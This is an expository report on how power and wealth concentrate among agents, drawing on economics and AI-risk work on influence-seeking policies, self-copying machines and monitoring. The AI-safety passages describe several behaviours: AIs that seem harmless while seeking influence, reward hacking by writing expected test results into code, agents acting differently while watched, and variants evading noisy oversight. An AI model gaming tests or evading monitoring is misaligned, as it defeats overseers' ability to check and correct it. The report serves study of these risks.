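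A state's POWER is an average over goals, so it depends on which goals are included. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney asks what we can predict about an agent when we know almost nothing about its goals. On his account, an agent has more power when it can bring about a wider range of probabilities over outcomes. An agent with any preferences at all will almost certainly choose one position over another if the first offers every option the second does and also lets the agent shift the probabilities further in every direction. Free money or computing power may come close to putting an agent in such a position.

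However, most choices involve giving something up, and Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what such agents will choose. His proof uses two positions, which are easy to compare with four possible outcomes. In the first, the agent can rule out one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. In the second, it can raise one outcome's probability to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each.

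| Agent's goal | Rule out one outcome | Favour one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid the one bad outcome | 1 | 5/6 |
| Reach the one good outcome | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The figures are the agent's chance of success. An agent that is easy to please prefers the first position, and one that is hard to please prefers the second, so neither position is more powerful for both. In a computing market, a payroll program that must never fail might want a reserved backup processor, while a research program might prefer a small chance of using the whole cluster. If each holds what the other wants, they can swap. Agents with different goals are therefore most likely to compete for all-purpose resources such as credits, and they have more opportunities to trade specialised ones.

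Tarsney finds that the usefulness of power best predicts an agent's behaviour when the agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. An agent that could bring about any outcome with certainty could get whatever it wanted most, so no other position could be better for it, and nearly absolute power is almost as attractive. In a world with many powerful actors, pursuing power brings risks and rules out other things an agent may want, so the usefulness of power predicts much less about its behaviour.

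A small bidder in a large market is in the second situation. Suppose it bids 10 credits when the others bid 990 in total, and gets 1% of the machine time under the proportional rule. To get 90%, it would have to bid 8,910 credits. It can't realistically get near-absolute power, so Tarsney's result gives little reason to expect it to try to dominate the market. It would still accept free credits, since it can ignore any it doesn't need. But when it buys a processor it gives up credits, and power alone doesn't determine whether the exchange is worthwhile.

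A small bidder has less to lose from a gamble. Suppose controlling the market is worth 100 to any bidder, and a bidder that tries to take control and fails is left with nothing. A bidder whose current position is worth 10 would try if its chance of success were above 10%, while one whose position is worth 60 would need a chance above 60%. Small bidders therefore hold back only while their chances are poor. If a flaw let any program take over the scheduler, the smallest bidder would have a strong reason to exploit it.

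Even then, an agent's gain need not be a loss to everyone else. Tarsney gives the example of friends ordering a pizza. They all like the same toppings, but each would give way if another asked for something different, so each has absolute power over the order. Power becomes at least partly competitive when agents want different things and will not defer to one another. Tarsney leaves open when disempowering others becomes a convergent instrumental goal.

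## How wealth concentrates through reinvestment and chance

An agent's share of the resources can grow even if it doesn't care what others hold. It only has to spend a smaller fraction of its wealth than they do, invest better, or have a run of luck.

### Unequal reinvestment

In an invented example, two agents start with 100 credits each. Each round, both earn 5%, then the first spends 1% of its wealth and the second spends 3%.

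| Rounds | First agent | Second agent | First agent's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| 50 | 694 | 250 | 73.5% |
| 100 | 4,813 | 625 | 88.5% |
| 200 | 231,690 | 3,910 | 98.3% |

Wealth both expands and concentrates here, and even the second agent's wealth grows sixfold in the first 100 rounds. Wealth would concentrate just as much without the expansion. If neither agent earned anything, they would have about 37 and 5 credits left after 100 rounds, and the first would again hold 88.5% of the total. The shares change only because the first agent keeps 99% of its wealth each round and the second keeps 97%.

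The shares are the same whether the first agent is saving for a purpose, like the bidder that held credits back for a more important round, or following a spending rule that its programmer never reconsidered. A lower return on larger holdings would slow the concentration. If the first agent ran short of good investments and its return fell to 2.9%, the shares would stop changing.

### Betting for growth

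How an agent invests its savings also matters. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time, and a bet on heads either doubles the stake or loses it.

| Share of wealth staked | Growth in expected wealth per round | Typical growth per round |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4% | 2.0% |
| 50% | 10% | −3.3% |
| 100% | 20% | Ruin at the first tails |

Typical growth is the agent's growth when exactly 60% of the tosses come up heads. If the agent stakes 50% of its credits on each toss, a win followed by a loss turns 100 credits into 150 and then 75. Expected wealth still rises, because a few very lucky runs raise the average.

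A stake of 20% gives the fastest typical growth. Betting to maximise the expected growth rate of wealth is called the Kelly criterion, after John Kelly, who published it in 1956. It amounts to maximising the expected logarithm of wealth after each bet.

In a market, the odds depend on what everyone else bets. The economists Lawrence Blume and David Easley showed in 1992 that a market still favours the rule with the highest expected growth in its share of wealth. If exactly one agent uses such a rule, that agent eventually holds all the wealth. But Sandroni (2000), summarising that work in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, notes that the most accurate forecasters need not win if nobody uses such a rule. In the coin example, an agent that knows the true odds but stakes half its wealth loses 3.3% a round. An agent that wrongly puts the chance of heads at 55% but follows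 Kelly's rule stakes 10% and gains about 1.5% a round.

### Patience and accurate beliefs

In later models, agents choose how much to save as well as what to bet on, which restores the link between accuracy and survival. *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (Blume and Easley, 2008) illustrates these models with a market in which one of two events happens each round. Suppose demand for processors is either high or low, with a 60% chance of being high each round. Agents can buy a contract that pays one credit if demand is high, or one that pays one credit if it is low.

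Each agent values every doubling of its consumption equally, so its best plan is to spend a fixed fraction of its wealth and divide the rest between the two contracts in proportion to the probability it gives each of paying out. If all agents spend the same fraction, the price of each contract equals the average of their probabilities for it, weighted by wealth.

Suppose one agent correctly puts the chance of high demand at 60%, while another puts it at 50%. If they have equal wealth, the contract on high demand costs 0.55. For each credit it invests, the accurate agent gets back about 1.09 when demand is high and 0.89 when it is low. The other agent gets back about 0.91 and 1.11, respectively. The accurate agent gains in 60% of the rounds, and in the long run its wealth grows about 2% a round relative to the other's.

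That rate equals the Kullback-Leibler distance between the other agent's belief and the truth. If event s has probability pₛ and the agent believes it has probability qₛ, the distance is

Σ pₛ log(pₛ/qₛ).

Here the distance is 0.6 log(0.6/0.5) + 0.4 log(0.4/0.5), or about 0.02. An agent's survival index is log β minus this distance, where β is the agent's discount factor. More patient agents have a higher β. In this example, an agent with a discount factor of 0.99 spends 1% of its wealth each round.

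| Agent | Discount factor | Believed chance of high demand | Survival index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient and accurate | 0.99 | 60% | −0.0101 |
| Patient and inaccurate | 0.99 | 50% | −0.0302 |
| Impatient and accurate | 0.97 | 60% | −0.0305 |

If an agent's index is below the highest in the market, its consumption falls towards zero. If all three agents trade, the first ends up with nearly everything. Without the first, the patient but inaccurate agent very slowly displaces the accurate one.

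Blume and Easley (2006) prove in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* that in any Pareto-efficient allocation, only the agents' discount factors and beliefs determine who survives, not their attitudes to risk or what they want the wealth for. Because the theorem covers every efficient allocation, a controller that maximised a fixed weighted sum of the agents' expected utilities, using each agent's own beliefs and discount factor, would eventually cut off the same agents as the market.

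*Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) explains intuitively why wealth moves to agents with accurate beliefs. Suppose one agent is certain that each round has a 50% chance of high demand, while another correctly puts the chance at 60%. The first agent considers an endless run with high demand in 60% of rounds practically impossible, so it sells its claims on credits in such a run for more credits in the runs it considers possible. The accurate agent buys those claims and receives the credits, because demand does turn out to be high in 60% of rounds.

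Selection can make the market's forecasts worse. Suppose the true chance of high demand is 60%, and two agents with equal starting wealth believe it is 50% and 70%. The contract on high demand then costs 0.60, which matches the true chance. But the first agent's belief is slightly closer to the truth by the Kullback-Leibler measure, so that agent ends up with all the wealth and the price moves to 0.50. More generally, as Massari points out in *The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies*, a market that selects its single most accurate agent loses the benefit of averaging opposite biases.

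### When the accurate agent loses

The theorem assumes complete markets. If no contract covers some event, an accurate agent may be unable to profit from another's mistake about it. In an example from Blume and Easley's survey, an asset doubles its buyers' money each round, but one of the two buyers believes it triples their money. Given the preferences in the example, the optimist saves 37.5% of its wealth each round and the accurate buyer saves 25%, so the ratio of the optimist's wealth to the accurate buyer's grows by half each round. After ten rounds, the accurate buyer's share of their joint wealth has fallen from half to less than 2%.

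The accurate buyer behaves sensibly by its own standards, since a return of two does not justify more saving. If it could sell the optimist a contract that pays only when the asset triples, it would collect the price and never pay out. Reinvestment is unequal here because the optimist is mistaken.

Beker and Chattopadhyay find that incomplete markets can eliminate the more patient or the more accurate agent, but that sometimes both agents survive. Coury and Sciubba find that a range of beliefs survives in such markets, including some that never converge to the truth. A market that sells processor time but offers no bets on future demand is incomplete, so the theorem gives little reason to expect the best forecasters to prevail there.

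The theorem also assumes that total resources stay within fixed bounds. In a growing economy, the outcome also depends on the shape of each agent's utility function. Suppose the agent with a discount factor of 0.99 values each doubling of consumption equally, while a rival with a discount factor of 0.97 values consumption by its square root, and both have accurate beliefs. In an economy of constant size, the first agent takes over. If the economy grows by more than about 4.2% a round, Blume and Easley's formula implies that the rival takes over instead. Extra consumption loses value more slowly for the rival as its consumption rises, so it puts off more of its spending to benefit from the growth.

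Selection among firms can work against those that maximise profit. In a study by Dutta and Radner, a firm that maximises the expected value of its future dividends pays out whatever it earns above some reserve, and a run of losses eventually exhausts that reserve. Firms that follow other rules may survive indefinitely, presumably because they hold more back. If new firms are varied enough, nearly all the survivors after a long time are firms that did not maximise profit. Their owners would have done better with higher dividends and an occasional bankruptcy, so the firms' survival does not show that large reserves were good for their owners.

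### Fair coins and unequal wealth

In the market for demand contracts, two agents with different beliefs can have equal survival indices. In that case, neither wins permanently, and each agent's share of the wealth repeatedly comes close to 100%. The yard-sale model is a simpler market in which luck alone produces a permanent winner.

Anirban Chakraborti proposed the model in 2002, according to *The Nonuniversality of Wealth Distribution Tails Near Wealth Condensation Criticality* (2020). Agents meet in random pairs, and one gains what the other loses, as happens when people trade at slightly wrong prices. The amount at stake is a fraction of the poorer agent's wealth.

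Suppose two agents hold 90 and 10 credits, and each round a fair coin moves 20% of the poorer agent's wealth from one to the other. After one round the poorer agent has either 12 or 8 credits, so its expected wealth is still 10. But a win and a loss, in either order, leave it with 9.6 credits. Its typical wealth therefore shrinks by about 2% each round, since √0.96 ≈ 0.98. After 100 rounds with as many wins as losses, it has about 1.3 credits, unless it overtook the other agent at some point.

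Kelly's rule explains the decline. The best stake on a fair bet at even odds is zero, but the poorer agent stakes 20% of its wealth every round. The richer agent risks the same 2 credits, but these are only about 2% of its wealth and reduce its growth rate very little. To avoid the decline, the poorer agent would have to win about 55% of the tosses.

According to *Extended Yard Sale model of wealth distribution on Erdős-Rényi random networks* (2025), the original Yard Sale model with many agents also always moves towards a state in which one agent holds everything. *Econophysics Through Computation* (2020) attributes this to agents dropping out one after another, since an agent with no wealth can no longer trade. Physicists call the result wealth condensation.

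Condensation depends on how the rule sets the stake. *On the Statistical Physics of Wealth Distribution* (2025) reports that the distribution settles down if the payer instead hands over a fraction of its own wealth, because rich agents have more to lose. But a rich agent would refuse such trades, whereas the rule that concentrates wealth lets it trade safely with poor agents. At a fraction of 20%, the agent with 90 credits would either lose 18 or gain 2 from an agent with 10 on each toss.

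### How redistribution stops condensation

In the usual extension of the model, each agent pays a tax proportional to its wealth, and all agents receive the same benefit. *Extended Yard Sale model of wealth distribution on Erdős-Rényi random networks* reports that any positive rate of redistribution prevents complete condensation.

The two-agent example shows why a small tax is enough to prevent a complete takeover. At a rate of 1%, the system collects 1 credit each round and returns half a credit to each agent. An agent with 10 credits pays 0.1 and receives 0.5, a net gain of 4%, which exceeds its typical loss of 2%. The percentage gain shrinks as the agent gets richer, and it equals the typical loss at about 16 credits. At a rate of 0.1%, the two are equal at about 2.3 credits, so a very small tax still prevents a complete takeover but leaves the agents extremely unequal.

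The same 1% tax would also limit concentration in the reinvestment example, holding the first agent's share at about 81%. A market that gives every agent new credits each round has a similar protection, because the grant is largest relative to wealth for agents that have almost nothing.

Redistribution can fail if the coin favours the richer agent, for instance because that agent has better information or can wait for a better price. Researchers call this bias a wealth-attained advantage. When it exceeds the rate of redistribution, condensation partly returns. *The Growth of Oligarchy in a Yard-Sale Model of Asset Exchange* (2016) describes the result as a single oligarch alongside an ordinary distribution of wealth among everyone else.

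Choosing who trades can also protect the poor. *Development of Econophysics* (2021) describes a related exchange model in which, if the poorest trader takes part in every trade, a poverty line emerges by itself and no trader stays below it. A scheduler could try something similar by always letting the poorest program trade next.

The yard-sale model shows that wealth can concentrate even when agents don't differ in skill, patience or goals. It is less informative about how fast wealth would concentrate in a real computing market, because its agents produce nothing and cannot refuse a trade. If each trade also made the poorer agent about 2% better off, for example by giving it a machine that suited its work, its typical wealth would stop falling.

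### Patterns that seek influence

Some arguments about AI risk also rely on selection. In *What failure looks like*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano describes patterns that try to expand their own influence, such as organisms, corrupt bureaucrats and companies obsessed with growth. Once such patterns appear, they tend to dominate a large system unless competition or deliberate suppression stops them.

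Christiano then applies this to machine learning. Training tries out a huge number of policies, meaning ways of choosing actions, and keeps those that score well. A policy that understands the world and seeks influence will score well, since doing the task well is a good way to gain influence. Christiano says he does not know how often such policies would arise. He worries because many goals lead to influence-seeking, while few match what the designers intended. He is partly reassured because training changes successful policies gradually, so a system may come to do roughly the right thing before it is sophisticated enough for influence-seeking to improve its score. Later, though, a little more influence-seeking might raise the score as much as a better grasp of the intended goal would.

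Influence-seeking programs that pass a test increase their share of the total only if they also do better than other programs afterward. Suppose ten of 100 candidate programs seek influence and all 100 pass. The influence-seekers still make up 10% of the total, but if their credits grew 2% faster per round than the others', they would hold about 45% after 100 rounds. Christiano expects them to do better because they look for every available channel of influence, and because rewarding systems for seeming harmless trains influence-seekers to seem harmless. Suppressing them would require overseers who can out-think them, so his argument is strongest for capable systems under weak supervision. He presents it as a plausible story and offers no measurements.

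*Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, reports that current AI systems routinely take unintended actions to score well, such as writing the expected test results directly into their code. It describes this behaviour as somewhat incoherent but increasingly similar to "fitness-seeking", a group of motives centred on doing well in training and evaluation. Seeking high scores is still quite different from gathering resources. *Fitness-Seekers*, also from Redwood Research, describes a more similar case, a "deployment influence seeker" that wants to be the system its developers choose to deploy, even if that means getting less reward. Such a system would want influence for its own sake, not as a means to another goal.

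### Processes that do not depend on particular agents

Christiano's argument depends on agents that seek influence. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, the AI researcher Andrew Critch tries to avoid relying on such agents. A RAAP is a process that tends to continue whichever agents carry out its steps. Critch's example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the rest keep going and the straggler catches up, and it hardly matters who walks in front.

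His main example is the "production web". Companies buy software that automates management, and those that don't fall behind. The automated companies trade more and more with one another and eventually use up resources that people need to live. In a second version engineers lose their jobs before managers do, and in a third the banks automate instead of being bypassed. All three end the same way because competitive pressure keeps favouring faster production. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who contributed to the idea and comments as tkgilbert, says that in such cases roles and market structure explain the outcome better than the choices of particular firms.

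Critch does not treat the process itself as an agent. He concludes from this that correcting or shutting down one company may achieve little, since another can take its place. Reducing the pressure on all the companies might work better.

Critics replied that competition explains why firms produce and reinvest, but not what they do with the proceeds. If each automated firm served its owners faithfully, it could accumulate wealth as fast as any rival and then spend it as its owners wished. On this view, the stories end badly because the individual systems have the wrong goals, which is the problem of aligning a single system. Critch answered that firms that aim only to acquire more will outcompete firms that spend something on other values, unless all of them can agree to hold back.

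How much this matters depends on how much wealth goes to other values. Suppose two firms start with equal wealth and earn the same return. One spends part of its wealth on its owners' welfare each round, while the other reinvests everything. If the first firm spends 1% a round, its share of their combined wealth falls from a half to a third in about 70 rounds. If it spends 0.01%, this takes about 6,900 rounds. The critics thought that the cost of preserving human values would be tiny even over very long periods. Critch agreed that the long-run cost is small, but expected that ignoring those values would bring a substantial advantage early on, while AI systems are spreading quickly. Neither side has measured this cost, but the critics' reply does show that selection for growth can be too slow to matter when the differences are small.

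### Telling selection from pursuit

An observer who sees only market totals can mistake selection for agents pursuing wealth. In the reinvestment example, combined spending falls from 2% of wealth to about 1.2% after 100 rounds, which could suggest that the agents are learning to save, even though neither has changed its habits.

Tracking individual agents shows whether their behavior has changed. If the average saving rate rises only because thrifty agents hold more of the wealth, selection explains the rise. If individual agents save more than they used to, they may be saving to pursue a goal, or their operators may have changed the rules they follow.

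Repeating the run with the same agents helps show whether luck decided the winner. In the yard-sale model, a new series of coin tosses will usually produce a different winner, whereas the same kind of agent keeps winning when patience or accuracy drives the result. But repetition does not distinguish selection for such traits from deliberate pursuit of resources, because an agent with a better plan for gathering resources would also keep winning.

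The more useful experiment changes whether resources help. Suppose the operator announces that all credits will become worthless in ten rounds. An agent that saves as a means to its goal will spend its credits before the deadline, while an agent with a fixed habit of spending 1% a round will still hold most of them when they expire. The change has to be new to these agents, because in a market where credits often expired, the surviving habits might include spending before a deadline, which would look like planning.

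The operator needs a different test to tell an agent that wants credits for their own sake from one that gathers them out of fixed habit. Both will keep gathering credits that stay valid but no longer help with their tasks. The operator can then close the usual way of earning credits and open an unfamiliar one. The agent that wants credits will look for the new way, while the one with the habit will keep trying the old one.

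These experiments are reliable only if agents behave the same way when they are watched. The influence-seekers that Christiano describes would have a reason to behave differently. If such an agent expected to gain influence by appearing uninterested in credits, it could stop gathering them until the test was over.

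## What happens when machines in a market copy themselves

In the reinvestment examples, an agent gained on others by spending less than they did. A machine that builds other machines can instead gain by copying itself before it makes anything its owner wants. *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, a working paper (Ely and Szentes, 2024), examines whether market prices would hold such machines back. It concludes that prices can do so if buyers know exactly how each machine's software behaves, but that if buyers are even slightly unsure, the only stable outcome leaves people with nothing to consume.

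### An economy that must replace its machines

The model has three goods: hardware, electricity, and a consumption good that stands for everything people want. The supply of electricity is fixed at one unit a round. H units of hardware and E units of electricity produce F(H, E) units of output, and doubling both doubles the output. Each unit of output can become a unit of either new hardware or the consumption good. Hardware lasts one round, so replacing all H units leaves F(H, 1) − H units of output for people to consume.

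An example invented for this report uses F(H, E) = 4HE/(H + E). This function violates one of the paper's technical conditions, which requires the marginal product of hardware to approach infinity as the amount of hardware approaches zero. Here it approaches 4, but this doesn't affect the results below.

| Hardware | Output | Left for people |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 0.83 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 2.67 | 0.67 |
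| 3 | 3 | 0 |

People do best with one unit of hardware. Beyond that, more hardware still raises output, but by less than the amount needed to replace it. At three units, replacing the hardware uses up all the output.

If people decide how to divide the output, a competitive market reaches the best economy without help. Each firm runs one unit of hardware on one unit of electricity. Each input costs one unit of the consumption good, so the firm pays 2, makes output worth 2 and breaks even.

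Ely and Szentes then let software make this decision. A machine with setting h turns its first h units of output into copies of itself, with the same software, and makes consumption good only from the rest. The firm decides how much electricity the machine gets and can always unplug it. A machine with h = 1 replaces itself and makes one unit of consumption good, which is what people want. A machine with h = 1.1 makes 1.1 copies and 0.9 units of consumption good from the same electricity.

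Ely and Szentes use a method from evolutionary biology to test whether an equilibrium lasts. They imagine that a copying error alters the software in a few machines, too few to affect prices. The equilibrium is stable if no such variant multiplies faster than the ordinary machines. At unchanged prices, a variant that makes 1.1 copies a round grows from 0.1% of all machines to 1% in about 24 rounds.

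### When buyers can read the software

If buyers can see a machine's setting h, machines with different settings sell at different prices. Ely and Szentes prove that every equilibrium is then efficient, as the first welfare theorem would suggest. They also prove that at least one of these equilibria is stable (Theorem 1).

In the constructed equilibrium, any machine with h above 1 has a price of zero. A firm that had a machine with an h of 1.1 would have to pay 1 for electricity to run it, and would get 0.9 units of consumption good and 1.1 copies that nobody will pay for. Running the machine would lose the firm 0.1, so the firm leaves it unplugged and it makes no copies.

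Other efficient equilibria are unstable. If every machine sells for 1 whatever its software, a 1.1 machine produces consumption good worth 0.9 and copies worth 1.1. The total of 2 is exactly what the machine and its electricity cost, so firms are willing to run it and the variant spreads. Its price depends entirely on resale, because each generation uses electricity worth 1 to make consumption good worth 0.9. A small discount would not stop the variant, since a firm that already had such a machine would run it as long as each copy sold for more than about 0.09. Transparency therefore allows prices to contain the variant, but does not guarantee that the market will settle on those prices.

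### When buyers see nothing

If buyers cannot see h, all machines sell at one price, and firms give each the same amount of electricity. The efficient economy is still an equilibrium, but the 1.1 variant now gets a full unit of electricity and grows by 10% a round. The welfare theorem no longer protects people, because the market cannot price h.

Only one other kind of equilibrium exists. In the example, three units of hardware share the electricity. Each machine gets a third of a unit and makes one unit of output, all of which goes into a single copy of itself. Machines and electricity are both free, and people consume nothing.

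According to Theorem 2, this machine-only economy is the only stable equilibrium. No variant can make more than one copy from one unit of output, so none can outgrow the existing machines. A variant that made 0.9 copies and 0.1 units of the consumption good would help people a little, but its numbers would shrink by 10% a round.

The machine-only economy has three times as much hardware as the efficient one, and its output is 3 instead of 2. This expansion results from selection, and no agent pursues it. The machines have no goals and follow a fixed setting. The firms do seek profits, but they earn none.

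### When buyers see a noisy signal

Ely and Szentes consider it most realistic that buyers observe a machine's performance imperfectly. In this version, a buyer sees a reading of how many copies the seller's machine made, with a random error of up to plus or minus *a*. Ordinary machines make one copy each, so their readings fall between 1 − *a* and 1 + *a*, and buyers pay the same price for any machine with a reading in that range. Theorem 3 states that the machine-only economy is again the only stable equilibrium, however small *a* is.

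The proof supposes that buyers treat variants as harshly as possible, destroying every copy that comes with a reading above 1 + a. The number of variants that make h copies is then multiplied each round by

h × G(1 + a − h),

where G(x) is the chance that the error is no larger than x. A variant's reproductive advantage grows in proportion to the number of extra copies it makes. Its risk of detection grows much more slowly at first, because a reading exposes a small variation only when the error is close to its maximum, and errors that large are rare. For a small enough variation, the advantage is greater than the risk.

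In the table, errors can be as large as 0.05. In the middle columns, the likelihood of an error falls steadily to zero as its size approaches 0.05. In the last two, errors of all sizes are equally likely.

| Copies a round | Chance of detection, large errors rare | Growth a round | Chance of detection, all errors equally likely | Growth a round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0025 | 0.125% | 0.12% | 2.5% | −2.3% |
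| 1.005 | 0.5% | About 0 | 5% | −4.5% |
| 1.01 | 2% | −1.0% | 10% | −9.1% |
| 1.05 | 50% | −47.5% | 50% | −47.5% |

When large errors are rare, the variant that makes 1.0025 copies grows fastest, but it takes about 1,850 rounds to go from 0.1% of machines to 1%. Halving the maximum error would cut the fastest growth rate to about a quarter of its value. Better monitoring therefore slows the spread of such variants a great deal, even if it cannot make the efficient economy stable.

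If all measurement errors are equally likely, every variant shrinks, and the efficient economy can be stable despite the noise. The proof does not cover this case because it requires the likelihood of an error to fall to zero at the edge of the range of possible errors. Ely and Szentes therefore slightly overstate their result when they write that even the slightest departure from perfect transparency leads to catastrophe. The condition is still reasonable, because very large measurement errors are usually rare.

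*An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025), a survey written for a handbook on the economics of AI, summarises the model as a case in which the price system fails to allocate productive resources. The survey's later version, which omits the model, calls advanced AI systems doubly inscrutable because nobody fully understands how large neural networks work and companies keep their data and training methods secret. Governments could reduce some of the opacity that causes the trouble by requiring companies to disclose these secrets, though this would not explain how the networks work.

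### Stricter buyers and longer records

The buyers in the model accept any reading that an ordinary machine could have produced, however unlikely. If errors followed a bell curve, which sets no limit on their size, the buyers would never reject a reading.

A stricter rule would work better. In the example with rare large errors, suppose an authority scraps a machine's copies whenever the reading is more than 0.04 above normal. It would scrap 2% of the copies made by ordinary machines and 3.1% of those made by a variant that produces 0.0025 extra copies. The variant's numbers would then fall by about 0.9% a round relative to ordinary machines. People would give up about 2% of their consumption to replace the scrapped machines.

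Competing buyers would not follow this rule voluntarily. If variants are 0.1% of all machines, more than 99.8% of the machines it rules out are ordinary, and a buyer who could get one at a discount would gain by taking it. The rule needs an authority to enforce it, and the model doesn't include one. Hadfield and Koh expect governments to consider minimum standards for training and testing AI agents. They also suggest something like occupational licensing, and platforms on which others can monitor what agents do. They leave open whether public or private bodies should run such a system.

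Buyers in the model also ignore ancestry, since each reading covers only one round. A variant that makes 0.0025 extra copies would stand out clearly if someone averaged about 600 readings. Collecting those readings from a single line of descent would take 600 rounds, by which time the variant would have roughly doubled in number. But in a market with a million machines, a variant with a 0.1% share has 1,000 machines, enough to supply the readings in one round. A registry that recorded which machines shared an ancestor could therefore expose the variant almost immediately.

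Hadfield and Koh say that no such registry exists for AI agents and that systems for identifying and registering agents are necessary. They warn that agents might erase or falsify their records. They cite the economist Harry Pei's result that when players can manipulate records, cooperation always breaks down among long-lived players but can sometimes survive among players with medium-length lives. Permanent records can also do harm, for instance if one accidental breach of contract puts an agent on a blacklist forever.

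### Copying, variation and electricity

A variant can spread only if its copies inherit its setting. In the model, each machine installs its own software on the machines it makes, and people cannot change it. Most software today spreads from a master copy that the developer keeps, so an error in one installed copy does not pass to others. In the example with rare large errors and the harshest buyers, owners could stop every variant from spreading by reinstalling the ordinary software on one machine in 500, chosen at random, each round. This would shrink each variant's numbers by 0.2% per round, while the fastest-growing variant gains only 0.12%.

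Ely and Szentes describe copying as a simplified model of any process in which AI helps to produce or promote more AI, such as AI systems training others. A new system is less certain to inherit its predecessor's tendencies exactly in such cases, but developers may also lack a trusted master copy to reinstall. Using a master copy is risky too, because an error in it reaches every machine at once, even without selection.

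Theorem 3 also requires variants that can differ from the ordinary machine by arbitrarily small amounts. If the smallest possible change were from 1 copy to 1.01, the buyers in the table would catch variants often enough to make them dwindle. But in many programs, a developer or a training process can adjust a setting by tiny amounts, so this minimum may not apply.

A single variation would not reduce the economy's consumption to zero. This is easier to see if owners can scrap surplus machines for free, which Ely and Szentes say would complicate the analysis without changing its character. Suppose buyers see nothing and every machine has ended up with the same setting h, above 1. Machines are then so plentiful that their price is zero, and firms run fewer of them with more electricity each. In the example, people consume (2 − √h)² units.

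| Copies each machine makes first | Consumption |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 1.1 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.34 |
| 3 | 0.07 |
| 4 | 0 |

Each further fall in people's consumption requires a new variant that prioritizes making even more copies. If the hardware limited each machine to at most 1.1 copies, people would keep about 90% of their original consumption. The theorems identify which equilibria are stable, but they do not describe how the economy moves between them or how long this takes.

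The remaining assumption is that electricity has no use except powering machines. People own the electricity, but this assumption makes owning it protect them less than it should. In the machine-only economy, a firm's one new machine is worth only what the old one cost, so the firm has nothing left to pay for electricity and people give it away. Ely and Szentes regard the ability to unplug machines as a best case for humans, but it does not save people in the model either, because firms cannot tell which machines to unplug.

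If a unit of electricity were worth 0.2 to people for heating their homes, they would not give it away, and the machine-only economy could not be an equilibrium. People's consumption could still fall from 1, but only as far as the equivalent of 0.2. They would lose this protection if a machine could take their electricity without consent instead of having to pay for it.

### Proposed changes to the model

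The economist Tyler Cowen responded to an earlier draft in Marginal Revolution's *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). He suggested dropping the assumption that doubling the inputs doubles the output, because rising costs would make it harder for machines with large effects on the world to keep reproducing. Rising costs might limit the number of machines, but the fixed supply of electricity already does that in the example, capping hardware at three units. A variant takes over because it multiplies faster than other machines, and costs that affect all machines equally would not remove that advantage.

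Cowen also noted that when people in the model detect a variant, they can only destroy it. He thought they might instead offer machines a contract that rewards good behavior. This would require machines with goals, whereas those in the model follow a fixed setting. A contract could work better with agents that pursue resources as a means to a goal, since an owner could offer them resources in exchange for useful work.

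His third proposal was to study variants that reproduce at the expense of other kinds of machine rather than of people. This is closer to the data centre, where a program that started extra copies of itself would first take processor time from other programs. The owners of those programs might notice slower service and complain, which would give the operator a signal that buyers in the model do not have.

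### Breeders and wild populations

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) makes a broader evolutionary argument, which Ely and Szentes say focuses on the possible fitness advantage of AI over humans. In Ely and Szentes's model, machines spread while helping people produce goods, and do not compete with people directly.

The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich answered Hendrycks in *The Selfish Machine*. They argue that people select AI systems with foresight and can favour traits such as docility and obedience, much as animal breeders do, so even a ruthless market need not favour selfish systems. They agree with Hendrycks that superintelligent systems that reproduced without human supervision could be a grave danger.

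Ely and Szentes's model shows a weakness in the comparison with breeding. Its firms also choose which machines to run, and would avoid a harmful variant if they could recognise it, but they cannot select against a difference too small to see. Real breeders, however, also keep pedigrees and decide which animals reproduce, and the firms in the model can do neither.

The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels address this question in a 2026 paper on "evolvable AI", meaning AI systems that can undergo evolution (Open Forum, *The evolution of AI*, 2026). They distinguish "breeder" settings, which humans control, from open "ecosystem" settings. They are concerned that an efficient self-replicating system would sooner or later divert resources it shares with people, such as energy and computing power (TechRadar, *Experts warn that evolving AI is like an invasive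 species*). In the model's terms, such a system would no longer need a firm to buy its electricity.

Boudry replied that Müller, Steels and Szathmáry had overstated how close AI is to a dangerous form of evolution. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), they invoke the precautionary principle, that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. The principle supports taking such measures now, such as keeping records of which systems produced which others, but it does not establish how near the danger is.

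Rana and Singh (2026) argue in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* that regulators need measurable thresholds to apply the distinction between breeders and ecosystems. They propose an "evolvability risk assessment" that would examine the whole system around an AI model. The calculations above suggest that it could measure how much faster one version spreads than the others and how often people replace a system's software from a source they have checked. If the replacement rate exceeds the fastest version's advantage, that version cannot spread by copying itself.

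## What happens to wealth inside learning systems run as markets

Some machine-learning systems are run internally as markets. Many small agents bid for the right to take the next action, and the designer pays a fixed reward for good results. Researchers call this market-based reinforcement learning, where reinforcement learning means learning from rewards instead of worked examples. These systems are the closest anyone has built to a market where programs compete for a machine, although their agents buy turns to act, not processors. An agent's wealth depends on what it has earned so far and affects how much influence it has later.

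### Holland's bucket brigade

In *Market-Based Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Worlds*, Kwee, Hutter and Schmidhuber trace the approach to John Holland's 1985 bucket brigade. Its agents are simple rules, each with a condition, a message and a balance called its strength. At every step, the rules whose conditions match the current messages bid based on their strength. The highest bidders post their own messages, some of which cause actions in the world, and pay their bids to the rules that set up their conditions one step earlier. When something useful happens, an outside critic adds to the strength of the rules active at that moment. The system replaces bankrupt rules with new ones that have some starting money.

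Payments carry the reward back to the rules that acted early. In a hypothetical example, three rules act in sequence. Each starts with 100 credits and always bids a tenth of its balance. The third rule receives 20 credits from the critic at the end of each run, and the first rule's payment leaves the system.

| Runs | First rule | Second rule | Third rule |
|---|---|---|---|
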